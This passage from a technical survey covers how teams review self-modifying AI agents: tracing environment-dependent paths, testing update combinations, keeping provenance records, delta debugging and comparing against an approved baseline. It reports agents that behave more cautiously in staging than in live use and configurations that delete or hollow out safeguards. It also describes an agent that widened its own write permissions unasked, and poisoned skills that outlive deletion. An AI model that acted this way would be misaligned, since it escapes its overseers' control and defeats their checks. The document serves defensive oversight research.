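That early alarm is useful, since the model might react to the word "staging" even without the profile edit. But the same rule flags every change that puts a sign of the environment where the model can read it. A team can reduce these alarms by keeping such signs out of the context unless the model needs them. In the example, the error-reporting code could read the log header directly.

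Even for ordinary code, no analyser can correctly tell for every program whether its behaviour depends on the environment. Suppose a perfect analyser existed, and it was given a program that runs some unrelated program Q and, if Q finishes, starts deleting things, asking first in staging but not in live use. This program's behaviour depends on the environment exactly when Q finishes, so the analyser could tell whether any program Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Every real analyser must therefore sometimes raise false alarms, miss real dependences or fail to give an answer.

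In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer complained that chaining together all potential information flows produces many false alarms, cases that cannot occur but that people still have to analyse. One reason is that influence does not always pass along the whole chain. For example, the environment might affect the content of a log entry, and the log might affect a decision, but the decision might use only the number of entries. The graph would still show a path from the environment to the decision.

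Wang, Hou and colleagues measured both types of error for their analysis tool. They inspected 100 of its reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool at its end couldn't do the reported harm, for instance because it only read from a database. Most false alarms therefore came from marking too many operations as dangerous, which is easier to fix than drawing arrows wrongly.

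They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that the search had not flagged, and found nine real risks. Most involved custom code or tools that the agent connects while running. Agents that rewrite themselves may be even harder to analyse, because the tools and control code they write need not follow any framework's conventions. Both error rates could be quite different for environment-sensing logic, since they depend on how well someone marks the signals.

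People and AI models can also read the configuration and judge what its prompts mean. However, in *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that AI reviewers shown complete cumulative diffs still approved, on average, about a quarter of the diffs that had a confirmed vulnerability. When the reviewers could also consult the whole codebase, they approved about a sixth of these diffs.

### The cost of checking combinations

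Many interaction failures involve no environment signal, so a search that starts from such signals will not find them. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another to its memory adds a new bank account. An existing rule gives everyone in the group access to every account in memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

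A reviewer who knew which rule to worry about could search for this combination. Otherwise, the reviewer may have to test combinations one by one, and their number grows quickly. Forty components form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. At one minute per test, the pairs take 13 hours and the triples almost a week.

Testing only the new combinations helps. Adding a component to the forty creates 40 new pairs and 780 new triples, which would take nearly 14 hours to test at the same speed. That is still slow for an agent that may submit several proposals a day, and one test per combination covers only a single task.

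Zhang, Liu and colleagues count only combinations of different types of component, with at most one item of each type. If an agent has n memories, n prompts or skills, and n tools, the number of combinations is

3n² + n³.

For n = 10 this gives 1,300, and one new item of any type adds 120. The count is smaller because it leaves out combinations within a type, such as two memories that are harmful only together.

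### Failures in ordinary updates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary updates cause failures of this kind. They kept the language model, Qwen3-32B, fixed and used existing self-improvement methods to update its memory, prompts, skills and tools. None of these updates was designed to do harm.

For each task and pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the original agent was safe and, with each update alone, it stayed safe and could still do the task. An eligible pair failed if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run showed that their combination caused the violation.

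They found 43 pairwise failures across three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Each row counts tests, and the same two updates can appear in many tests with different tasks. On AgentDojo, the researchers used 60 variants of one banking task, in which a user asks the agent to calculate a refund. They paired one tool update separately with one memory update and nine prompt updates, so the 22 failures come from at most ten different pairs. The Agent-SafetyBench figure is based on only 11 eligible tests.

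Agent Security Bench covers more ground, with 47 tasks for ten agents in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The researchers gave each agent one new tool that could have serious consequences, and kept a set of updates only if no single update led the agent to use that tool. The rate still reflects their choice of tools. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems.

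The researchers also looked for failures that occur only when three updates are combined. For each triple, they ran all eight combinations, from the original agent to the agent with all three updates. They counted a failure only if the other seven combinations were safe and the agent could still do its task. They found 15 failures among 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and three among 578 on Agent Security Bench. A reviewer who had tested every pair of updates on the same tasks would have missed all 18.

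### Checking only the combinations that a change affects

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a way to avoid testing everything. They store possible interactions in a hypergraph, a graph in which one link, called a hyperedge, can join any number of nodes. Each node is a particular version of a memory, prompt, skill or tool. An ordinary graph joins nodes only two at a time, so it cannot directly represent three updates that are dangerous together but safe in pairs.

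When an update arrives, their system analyses only the part of the hypergraph within three steps of the related components. It uses past interactions in that part to propose new combinations that include the changed component, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. The rest of the hypergraph stays unchanged.

While the agent is running, the monitor tracks which components contribute to its next action. When all the members of a hyperedge are active at once, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe. This catches interactions that no test triggered when the update was accepted, but only if the hypergraph contains them.

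The researchers compared this monitor with three alternatives. One checks every action. SHE, by Qu and colleagues, re-evaluates the whole configuration for safety and usefulness after each update. HarnessLens, by Xu and colleagues, tests only the behaviour that an update is likely to affect. The results on AgentDojo were:

| Method | Failures left, out of 157 | Tasks completed | Extra seconds per task |
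|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 22 | not reported | 0 |
| Check every action | 1 | 58.6% | 103.9 |
| SHE | 6 | 57.3% | 77.1 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 52.9% | 33.8 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 59.2% | 32.5 |

The result for SHE is the most relevant to the case for re-analysis. SHE evaluated the whole configuration and used 1,200 validation runs per update, but six failures remained. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that such an evaluation reveals only the interactions that its test tasks activate. A test can therefore miss a dangerous combination of components even when every component is in place.

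The hypergraph monitor needed only 82 validation runs per update and checked about a third of the agent's actions. It left no failures on Agent-SafetyBench, where it checked about a fifth of actions, and one failure on Agent Security Bench, where it checked about a quarter. On Agent Security Bench, it added 19.8 seconds per task, while checking every action added 80.5 seconds.

The size of the neighbourhood affects safety, usefulness and running time. On AgentDojo, a radius of two steps left four failures and added 30.1 seconds per task. Three steps left two failures and added 32.5 seconds. Four steps also left two failures but added 49.7 seconds. The share of completed tasks fell from 60.5% at two steps to 58.0% at four.

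Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On AgentDojo, for example, the agent completed its task in only one more test out of 157 with the monitor than with a check on every action. The monitor's clearest advantage is speed, since it added about a third as much time as checking every action and left almost as few failures.

The monitor also had an advantage that a real reviewer would lack, because once a combination was active, it checked the action against the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to score the agent. The experiment therefore tests how well using the hypergraph to decide when to check works, but does not show how well a team could recognise an unsafe action without a ready-made rule.

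## The case for recording where each component came from

A path search can show that the environment's name controls whether the agent asks before deleting, but not why the path exists. The reviewer could break the path by undoing the header edit, the context edit or the profile edit. If the header edit were undone, engineers would again confuse staging logs with live ones, and if the profile edit were undone, teams could again lose each other's staging data. To choose sensibly, the reviewer needs to know what each edit was for and what has come to depend on it, which is the information a provenance record keeps.

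### What a record contains

The gate should write the record when it accepts a proposal, because the evidence is then at hand. The record of the context edit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | the exact diff and an identifying number |
| Author | the agent, with the version of its model |
| Parent version | the configuration after the header edit |
| Stated purpose | add details from the log header to error reports |
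| Evidence | test results for the parent and the new version |
| Evaluator version | the gate and tests in use that day |
| Data read and written | reads log headers, writes to the shared context |
| Assumptions | no decision depends on the header fields |

Ordinary version control already stores the first four. The others usually end up in scattered test reports, or nowhere.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping rejected candidates as well as the evaluator's version. A reviewer can use the rejected candidates to tell whether an accepted edit passed on the first attempt or only after nineteen variants of the same idea had failed. A pass after that many failures is more likely to be luck.

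### Protecting the records

A record is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. One common protection is an append-only log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. A hash function computes the fingerprint, a short string that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the text. If r_k is the k-th record, its fingerprint is

h_k = Hash(h_{k−1}, r_k).

Altering an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the gate should also store the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent cannot write.

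Signatures add proof of who made a record. In-toto is an open framework for securing the steps by which software is built. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the fingerprints of the files that went in and came out, and the project's owner signs a separate plan stating which steps must happen and who may perform them. SLSA, a related specification, defines levels of assurance for such statements. At its third build level, the build platform must keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. The equivalent rule for a self-modifying agent is that the gate signs the records and the agent never has access to the key.

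These methods protect what is in the log, but they do not ensure that every change gets into it. The program that starts the agent can ensure this by refusing to load any configuration without a matching signed record.

### Components that merge or change

Records are easy to follow while each component comes from one proposal. They get harder to follow after a few months, when an agent may have merged three prompts into one and rewritten the result twice. W3C PROV, a standard for describing provenance, handles this by treating every version as a separate entity. An activity, such as a merge, uses some entities and generates others, and a new entity can derive from any number of old ones. The merged prompt therefore has three parents, each with its own record.

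*Forget the Lineage* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) defines the closure of a set Φ of stored items as Φ and everything that descends from it:

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

where Anc(o) contains all the ancestors of item o. Suppose Alice tells the agent her new door code on Monday. That evening, the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note that Alice has a new code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The closure of Alice's message contains all four items, and a reviewer who deletes only the message leaves three descendants behind.

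Software that merges items can lose this information by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of its merging stage rebuilt each item's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now count the supporting evidence before and after every merge, and a regression test checks that none disappears.

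Edits can also remove labels inside a component. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) tracked a marked table in an agent's tool file while GEPA, an automatic optimiser, rewrote the file. All 20 accepted edits to a file containing the table removed the table's original name, but none removed its identifying content. A search by name would have missed the table, so a record should identify components by content as well.

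Summaries are the hardest case for provenance and raise a serious objection to relying on it. When a model condenses fifty conversations into one paragraph, nobody can say exactly which conversation produced which phrase. Chen and colleagues accept that some lineage is lost in summarisation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that 153 of 435 works covered provenance, mostly through static logs, and that preserving it through lossy summaries was the least studied area.

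A cautious system can list everything the model read as a parent of the summary, as in the example of Alice's door code. This includes every source the system recorded, but after a few rounds almost every item may descend from almost every other. Keeping the source texts helps more, because a reviewer can regenerate the summary without a suspicious source and compare the two versions.

For greater precision, *LMLineage* (2026) estimates the origin of each sentence. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. It also traced a destructive command to the fragment of a web page that had introduced it. These are demonstrations, and a quantitative test of its use in compacting memory was still under way when the paper appeared.

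### Reviewing the proposals behind a path

Once a path search has raised an alarm, the records turn the path into a list of proposals. If prov(e) is the set of proposals that created or altered arrow e, the reviewer should read together

prov(e_1) ∪ prov(e_2) ∪ … ∪ prov(e_m).

In the staging example, this gives the header, context and profile edits.

None of the three stated purposes refers to live use or requires the agent to be more careful in tests than with customers. A reviewer can therefore keep the header edit, narrow the context edit so that only the error reporter receives the header fields, and require confirmation before deletion in both environments. These changes preserve all three purposes, which would be hard to do if the reviewer had only the current configuration.

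### Reopening an approval

The gate reasonably accepted the context edit on the assumption that no decision depended on the header fields. The profile edit makes that assumption false. If the gate checks the data each new proposal reads against the assumptions in earlier records, it can flag the conflict when the profile edit arrives and reopen the approval of the context edit.

The same method works when the change comes from outside the configuration. If the provider replaces the model, the reviewer can list every approval whose evidence came from the old one. If a test turns out to have been faulty, the reviewer can use the evaluator version to find the approvals that relied on it.

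Reopening an approval also raises doubts about anything built on that component. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives a correction. Replacing the stored policy leaves behind any summaries and caches the system made from the old one. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) therefore treats repair as a cascade. The system withdraws the affected descendants and publishes a repaired item only together with, or after, the repaired items it depends on.

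Deleting a harmful component can leave the harm in other components derived from it. In Chen and colleagues' SkillJack experiments, agents turned records containing harmful material into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the source records, 80% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded.

Permissions can also become out of date. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme by Zhang and Zhang in which a person who grants an agent authority also specifies which changes to the agent leave the grant valid. After any other change, the grant lapses, even for requests it would have covered. This catches a problem that permission checks usually miss, in which a changed agent makes the same request as before.

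How much work reopening approvals creates depends on how people write the assumptions behind them. An approval that assumes "nothing else changes" would have to be reopened after every proposal. Assumptions that name particular data and decisions would reopen approvals less often, and a program can check them.

### Finding the responsible changes by removal

If a reviewer sees a failure but has no suspicious path to start from, they can rebuild the configuration without some of the accepted changes and see whether the failure disappears. The records provide the diffs and the order in which to apply them.

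Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe an efficient way to do this, called delta debugging. It begins with a version that works and a set of changes that together make it fail:

1. Split the changes into two groups and test each group alone.
2. If one group is enough to cause the failure, discard the other changes and return to the first step.
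3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time. If the failure persists without a group, discard that group.
4. If no group can go, split the changes into smaller groups and repeat. Stop when the groups are single changes and the failure needs every one of them.

Suppose an agent has accepted twelve changes and fails only when changes 3 and 9 are both present. The search might go as follows, skipping any set it has already tested.

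| Test | Changes applied | Failure? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–6; 7–12 | no | use four groups |
| 3–6 | 1–3; 4–6; 7–9; 10–12 | no | leave out one group at a time |
| 7 | 4–12 | no | keep 1–3 |
| 8 | 1–3, 7–12 | yes | discard 4–6 |
| 9 | 1–3, 10–12 | no | keep 7–9 |
| 10 | 1–3, 7–9 | yes | discard 10–12 |
| 11–14 | 1–2; 3; 7–8; 9 | no | leave out one group at a time |
| 15 | 3, 7–9 | yes | discard 1–2 |
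| 16 | 3, 9 | yes | discard 7–8 |

Tests 12 and 14 showed that changes 3 and 9 do no harm alone, so the search ends after 16 tests. Splitting the six changes differently at test 11 can raise the total to 22. Testing all pairs would take 66 tests. A reviewer who tries the pairs in random order and stops at the first failure would need about 34 on average.

The search also works when the reviewer doesn't know how many changes combined to cause the failure. If it took three, a reviewer testing pairs instead would find nothing and would then have to test up to 220 triples.

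These savings aren't guaranteed. Zeller and Hildebrandt prove that n changes can take up to n² + 3n tests, which is 180 for twelve changes and far more than the number of pairs. The worst case arises when most tests give no clear result, which can happen with agents because removing one change may break another that depends on it. In an example with eight changes, many partial combinations gave unclear results, and the search needed 19 tests to find the three changes responsible.

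Provenance records can reduce this problem because they show which changes depend on which. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* reports significant improvements from grouping related code changes and ruling out combinations that cannot work.

The final set is minimal only in the sense that removing any single change from it stops the failure. A smaller set might exist elsewhere among the twelve. A reviewer also has to check that the failure stays the same throughout the search. When Zeller and Hildebrandt counted any crash as a failure, the search could end with an input that crashed the program differently from the original, so they repeated some searches and compared where the crashes occurred. With an agent, the reviewer should check that each failing version breaks the same rule through the same kind of action. In the staging example, each test would have to compare the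 agent's behaviour in staging and in live use.

The method has worked well on ordinary software. The Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced these to three actions and one line in 139 automated runs. More recently, *DDOR* (2026) used delta debugging to find the smallest part of a prompt that makes a language model refuse a harmless request.

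### When the agent's behaviour varies

Delta debugging was designed for tests that give the same answer every time. *Chronicle* (2026) lists several reasons rerunning an agent rarely reproduces what it did. Language models can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The outside data that tools read may have changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

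A single wrong result can mislead the whole search. Suppose the agent fails in 30% of runs with both changes 3 and 9 and in 2% of all other runs. Four of the sixteen tests in the table should show a failure. If the reviewer runs each test once, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. A missed failure makes the search keep changes that it should discard, while a failure for some other reason can make it discard change 3 or 9.

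Repeating each test solves most of this. The reviewer could run every version 30 times and call it faulty if at least four runs fail. If the runs are independent, this rule misses a real combination 0.9% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.3% of the time, so all sixteen tests give the right answer about 93% of the time. The search takes 480 runs, compared with 1,980 for testing every pair this way. Detecting a rarer failure takes many more runs, and a reviewer who doesn't know the two rates has to estimate them first.

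Replay can remove some of the variation. Chronicle runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from a recording. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions. But when a change alters what the model reads, the model's recorded answer no longer applies, and the reviewer has to call it again. Replay therefore helps more with edits to tools and control code than with edits to prompts or memory.

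Even the decision to start a search should rest on several runs. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a repair system that combines diagnoses from different runs before it edits the configuration, because a single failure can be an accident.

### Records for agents that modify themselves

The most detailed proposal for self-evolving agents is SAVER, the framework of Chen and colleagues. Its name comes from the five fields of a record:

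- the substrate, which is where the information is stored, such as a memory or a workflow rule;
- the adaptation, which is what happened to it, such as a summary or a move;
- the violation, which is the safety condition that failed to carry over;
- the exposure, which is where the failure became visible;
- the response, which is the means of containing or repairing it.

In the staging example, the substrate is the shared context, and the adaptation is that a label meant for engineers became an input to a decision. The violation is the label's wider authority, and the exposure is the difference between staging and live use. The response is to confine the label to error reports. Chen and colleagues add that when information moves to a more powerful role, the record should list which of its original restrictions it kept and which it lost. They present SAVER as a way to analyse changes and do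 not test it as a working system.

Two existing systems provide parts of what such records need. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes Autogenesis, which gives every prompt, tool and memory its own version history, so a reviewer can roll one back without the others. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that logs the agent's whole working state as a sequence of events, including changes to the agent's own rules. A reviewer can replay a run as it was before a change and see where behaviour diverged afterwards. The system's developers say they have not evaluated this on a self-improving agent.

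In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tie an agent's permissions to its ancestry. Each new version needs a complete lineage, and revoking an ancestor invalidates the versions that depend on it. Their software reproduced all 32 expected decisions in tests involving two modified agents, one of them a Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered editing tool. Their proofs assume that every action passes through the system and that the lineage is complete.

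The measured benefits so far come mostly from narrower uses. Chen and colleagues report three:

| System | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AuthMem-Bench | labels memories with the authority of their source | unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0% over 350 pairs of cases |
| PoisonedEvolution gate | requires evidence for a new skill to come from varied sources | blocked all 25 harmful candidates that relied on one group of sources |
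| SafeEvolve | repairs and retires skills, partly according to their lineage | harmful behaviour carried into new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of cases |

With the labels, agents completed about as many authorised tasks as before (40.0% compared with 39.7%). SafeEvolve reduced success on useful tasks in later sessions from 53.3% to 40.7%. It also combines several measures, so the lineage data may explain only part of the gain. All three studies concern harmful material that someone planted. They are good evidence that agents can use records of origin, but they don't measure how often such records help a reviewer find an accidental interaction failure.

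### Good origins and wrong explanations

A component's origin does not show whether it is safe. All three edits in the staging example came from a trusted agent, had an honest purpose and passed the gate, so a reviewer who approved components because of their origin records would have approved the fault. These records are useful after another method has raised an alarm, and for judging whether old evidence still applies. They complement path searches and tests but cannot replace them.

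A bad origin is more informative than a good one. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that an agent may read untrusted text, summarise it and save the summary under its own name. A reviewer who sees only the latest author would treat the summary as the agent's own work, but the lineage shows that it came from untrusted text.

There may also be a legal reason to keep records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

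The purposes an agent states may also be wrong, because a language model's explanation can be incomplete or invented. A reviewer should separate what the gate observed, such as the diff and the test results, from what the agent claimed, such as the purpose and the assumptions. The claims are still useful because a reviewer can check them. If an agent says an edit improves error reports, but the edit also changes when the agent asks for permission, the reviewer has reason to look closer, whether the explanation was careless or false.

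## The case for periodic comparison with the approved original

If the agent deleted a safeguard three months ago, comparing the current configuration with an approved baseline will reveal the deletion, because the missing lines appear in the diff. A path search won't reveal it, because it covers only what the configuration contains now. Component records don't lead reviewers to it either, since reviewers usually look up a component's record because they have found the component. The comparison also reveals losses that were each too small for the gate to reject.

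### Fixed and moving points of comparison

Let q(H) be the score of configuration H on a set of safety tests, and suppose that the original scores 0.90. A gate that tolerates losses under 0.05 can apply this limit to the parent version,

q(H_{k−1}) − q(H_k) < 0.05,

or to the approved baseline,

q(H_0) − q(H_k) < 0.05.

The agent now submits ten changes, each of which costs 0.04. The table gives the scores if every change persists.

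| Change | Score | Loss from parent | Loss from baseline | Limit against parent | Limit against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.04 | pass | pass |
| 2nd | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.08 | pass | fail |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.12 | pass | fail |
| 10th | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | pass | fail |

A gate that compares each proposal with its parent accepts all ten changes, for a total loss of 0.40. A gate that compares each proposal with the baseline rejects the second change and keeps the total loss below 0.05 however many proposals follow. But the first change uses up most of the allowance, so a trivial early edit can block a useful later one.

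If the gate allows no loss, the induction argument applies and the two rules protect the baseline equally well, provided the gate makes no mistakes.

Measurement error is another reason to compare with the approved original. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 at the 5% significance level, a reviewer needs about 1,000 runs of each version, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 takes only about 20. Comparison with the original therefore makes losses obvious once they have added up, even if each was too small to detect with a practical number of runs, although by then the agent has been working with them for some time.

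*HarnessX* describes a run in which this happened on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The gate allowed two attempts per task, which helped hide the losses. If the agent's chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60%, its chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 99% to 84%, so the gate often doesn't detect the drop. Over 15 rounds, the agent never scored above its initial 73.8% and finished at 49.5%.

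A comparison with the original can miss a decline that follows an improvement, as in the run where a sixth similar edit caused a sudden drop. The agent was handling customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. Its compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then slipped to 94.7% by round 6, before the sudden drop in round 7. At round 6 the agent was still doing better than the original, so a comparison with the original would have shown no problem, even though the agent had lost half of its gain. A reviewer should therefore also compare the agent with the best version that has passed a full review since the original was approved.

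### What the comparison shows in the staging example

A reviewer who runs the baseline and the current configuration in both environments can calculate

Δ = [P_k(ask | staging) − P_0(ask | staging)] − [P_k(ask | live) − P_0(ask | live)],

where P_0 refers to the baseline and P_k to the current configuration. After the header, context and profile edits, Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, the largest possible value. If the edits had made the agent more careful everywhere, Δ would be 0.

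Subtracting the baseline removes differences that reviewers have already approved, but it also hides faults that were there from the start. If the model itself recognises staging and behaves better there, it does so under both configurations, so the comparison doesn't show it. The reviewer therefore has to test noninterference directly when first approving the baseline, and check for ordinary faults then too. In the example, the baseline never asks before deleting, so a configuration that matched it perfectly wouldn't ask either.

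### Storing the baseline

A copy of the prompts is not enough. To repeat the comparison months later, a reviewer needs:

- the whole configuration, including memory, permissions and control code;
- the exact version and settings of the model;
- the tests, the evaluator and the test environment, with copies of any outside data that the tools read;
- the result of every run, since averages hide how much the agent varies;
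- the list of paths from environment signals that reviewers approved as legitimate.

Memory is the easiest item to leave out of the baseline, because it changes during ordinary work and often without a proposal. *Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that persistent agents can alter the conditions behind their future actions faster than anyone adequately observes the changes, and that oversight has to cover the layers that drive behaviour. By that standard, a baseline without memory is inadequate for an agent that relies on its notes.

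The agent must not be able to edit the baseline, the tests or the rules that trigger a comparison. If it could quietly update the baseline, the baseline would match the current configuration every time. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly argues that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is just another thing for it to optimise.

The tests should stay fixed too, with new ones added beside them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers gave each new capability its own acceptance tests. At every release, they also reran the original safety checks and recorded whether these still held without modification. If a team has to reword an old check before a new version can pass, that change should be reviewed separately.

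### When to compare

A full comparison after every change would take too much work, so a team needs rules for when to make one. The thresholds below are only illustrations, because nobody has yet measured which work best.

| Trigger | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accepted changes | every 10 changes | small losses add up |
| Elapsed time | every month | memory and outside services change without proposals |
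| Behavioural distance | a 10-point shift in any type of decision | a few edits can have a large effect |
| Permissions or safeguards | any change, before it takes effect | the agent may gain power or lose protection |
| Model or evaluator | any change | earlier test results may no longer apply |

The number of changes allowed between comparisons depends on the gate's tolerance. If the gate allows a loss of up to 0.01 per change and the team can accept a total loss of 0.10, the team should compare the configuration with the approved original at least every ten changes. Errors by the gate can increase the loss, which is a reason to compare more often.

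Behavioural distance should measure decisions, since the length of a diff says little about its effect. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule. For the decision to ask before deleting, one suitable measure is

d = max over task types c of |P_k(ask | c) − P_0(ask | c)|.

The maximum matters because an average can hide a complete reversal. If the agent stops asking on one of twenty task types and stays the same on the rest, the average shift is 5 points, but d is 100. A small d does not prove that the agent is safe. Scrivens's guarantee for versions close to a verified original depends on a known limit to how far a change of a given size can shift behaviour, and nobody knows such a limit for prompt edits.

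Changes to permissions need an immediate trigger because the agent can use a new permission within seconds. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) reports a case from Dispach, a system for running agents that gives every agent a tool for changing its own configuration. A user asked an agent to create a file somewhere it had no permission to write. Without being asked to widen its permissions, the agent added the user's home directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. Dispach's developers responded with a stricter rule that lets an agent change settings that grant it abilities but never those that set its limits.

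A change of model can expose damage that earlier tests could not detect. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) tested an agent whose notes contained login credentials and four written safeguards against using other people's. In one experiment, a gate that checked for harm accepted the deletion of three safeguards. The margin, the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let the harm through, fell from two to one. After the deletions, the agent misused credentials in only 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. With two stronger models, the rate stayed at or below 5%. The paper recommends auditing the configuration again after any change of model.

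When the model changes, the reviewer should run both the baseline and the current configuration under the new model. If both get worse, the model is the more likely cause. If only the current configuration gets worse, something the agent changed since the baseline has made that configuration more fragile.

### Reviewing the difference

The reviewer reads a single diff between the baseline and the current configuration. It omits edits that the agent later undid, and related edits can appear side by side even if the agent made them months apart. In the staging example, the header, context and profile edits form one short diff, and the reviewer can see how the environment's name leads to the choice of profile.

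After hundreds of changes, the diff may be almost as long as the configuration. Sorting it by component helps. Zhang and colleagues point out that one update can alter several components and is too coarse a unit for safety analysis. A sensible reading order is deletions and permission changes first, then new data paths, then rewordings. But reading the diff is not enough, as the AI reviewers' misses in Steinberg and Gal's experiment showed.

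The reviewer then reruns the stored tests on both versions, in staging and in an environment that resembles live use, and records what the agent attempted as well as what happened. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* explains that if a safeguard blocks harmful actions, the count of harmful outcomes is zero whether or not the agent attempted any. Two versions can therefore have identical outcomes even though one of them depends entirely on the safeguard.

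### Restoring, reapplying or approving

Restoring the baseline is the quickest response to a serious problem. It returns the configuration to a known state but discards useful changes along with harmful ones. It also cannot recover deleted records or recall emails. Wei and colleagues note that a rollback covers only the effects the recovery system was built to reverse, and recommend spending limits and separate authorisation for consequential actions. Researchers would need to test whether a restored agent behaves as it did before.

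The reviewer can instead restore the baseline and reapply selected changes. Twenty accepted changes have more than a million possible subsets, so the chosen one is usually a configuration that nobody has tested. It needs the same full review as any other candidate, particularly if a discarded change was limiting the effects of one that was kept. Sometimes a rewrite is better than any subset. In the telecoms run, the agent kept adding reminders until they conflicted, and the system recovered after an edit replaced them all.

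If the current configuration passes the full review, the team can approve it as the new baseline. Later diffs become shorter, and improvements become part of the standard that later versions have to meet. Skipping the review turns this step into a loophole. Suppose the second change in the first table fails, and the team responds by approving the version with the first change as the new baseline. The second change now costs only 0.04 against that baseline, so it passes. After R new baselines, the total loss can reach

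(R + 1) × 0.05.

Approving a new baseline after every accepted change is the same as comparing each version with its parent.

Approving a new baseline too early can also hide a failure caused by edits interacting. If the team approves the configuration after the context edit without searching for paths, the header and context edits become part of that baseline. In the next diff, the reviewer sees only the profile edit, a small change that makes the agent more careful in staging.

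To prevent this, a team can keep the first baseline permanently and compare each candidate with both the first and the latest baselines. The team should justify in writing any deliberate loss since the first baseline. Sengupta's lifetime error budget follows a similar principle.

### Holding safeguards to a fixed reference

Between full comparisons, a gate can check the most important parts of the configuration against a reference. The simplest check is whether a safeguard is still there, but a safeguard can stop working while keeping its name. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses the term "hollowing" for cases where something keeps its structure but loses its content, and so passes a gate that checks only structure. Its developers recorded 14 instances in their own project.

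Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) propose semantic floors in *Gate presence is not a safety invariant*. According to So and colleagues, a semantic floor checks that an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference gate, not just that it exists. Suppose a function requests the owner's approval before the agent deletes a record, and the agent rewrites it to treat a missing answer as approval. The function still exists and still requests approval. A behavioural check would run both versions on the same stored cases, including one where the owner doesn't answer, and find that only the reference version stops the deletion.

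So and colleagues point out that semantic floors can miss the loss of a redundant safeguard. If two safeguards each prevent the same harm, deleting one doesn't change the agent's behaviour under the current model, so the agent still passes a check of its present behaviour. A reviewer needs to compare the configuration with the baseline to see that one safeguard is gone.

Another method is to freeze the text of the safeguards. In four of So and colleagues' runs, a language model rewrote the configuration to make it cheaper, and the gate each time reset the safety text to the parent's version. Since no version could change that text, it always matched the original. The final configurations caused no harm under the model used in the runs and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B. They also completed more tasks than those from the other runs with free rewriting, so freezing had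 no visible downside, though four runs are too few to rule one out.

Freezing a rule preserves its wording, but changes elsewhere in the configuration can still weaken its effect. One of the four configurations gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that advised against extra account checks. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, the automatic optimiser, three times without freezing anything. It left the credential rules unchanged, but in two runs it turned the note template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. Under Qwen3-30B, those two configurations misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original. The numbers are small, but they show why a comparison with the original has to include text that nobody has labelled as safety text.

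### Anchors in program code

The most detailed results on protecting selected parts come from work on program code that a model repeatedly rewrites. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) started with 24 short programs and had models revise each one over ten rounds, for example to add features or improve speed. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 chains of revisions ended with more vulnerabilities than the original program. Even when the model was asked to strengthen security, 28.6% of chains did.

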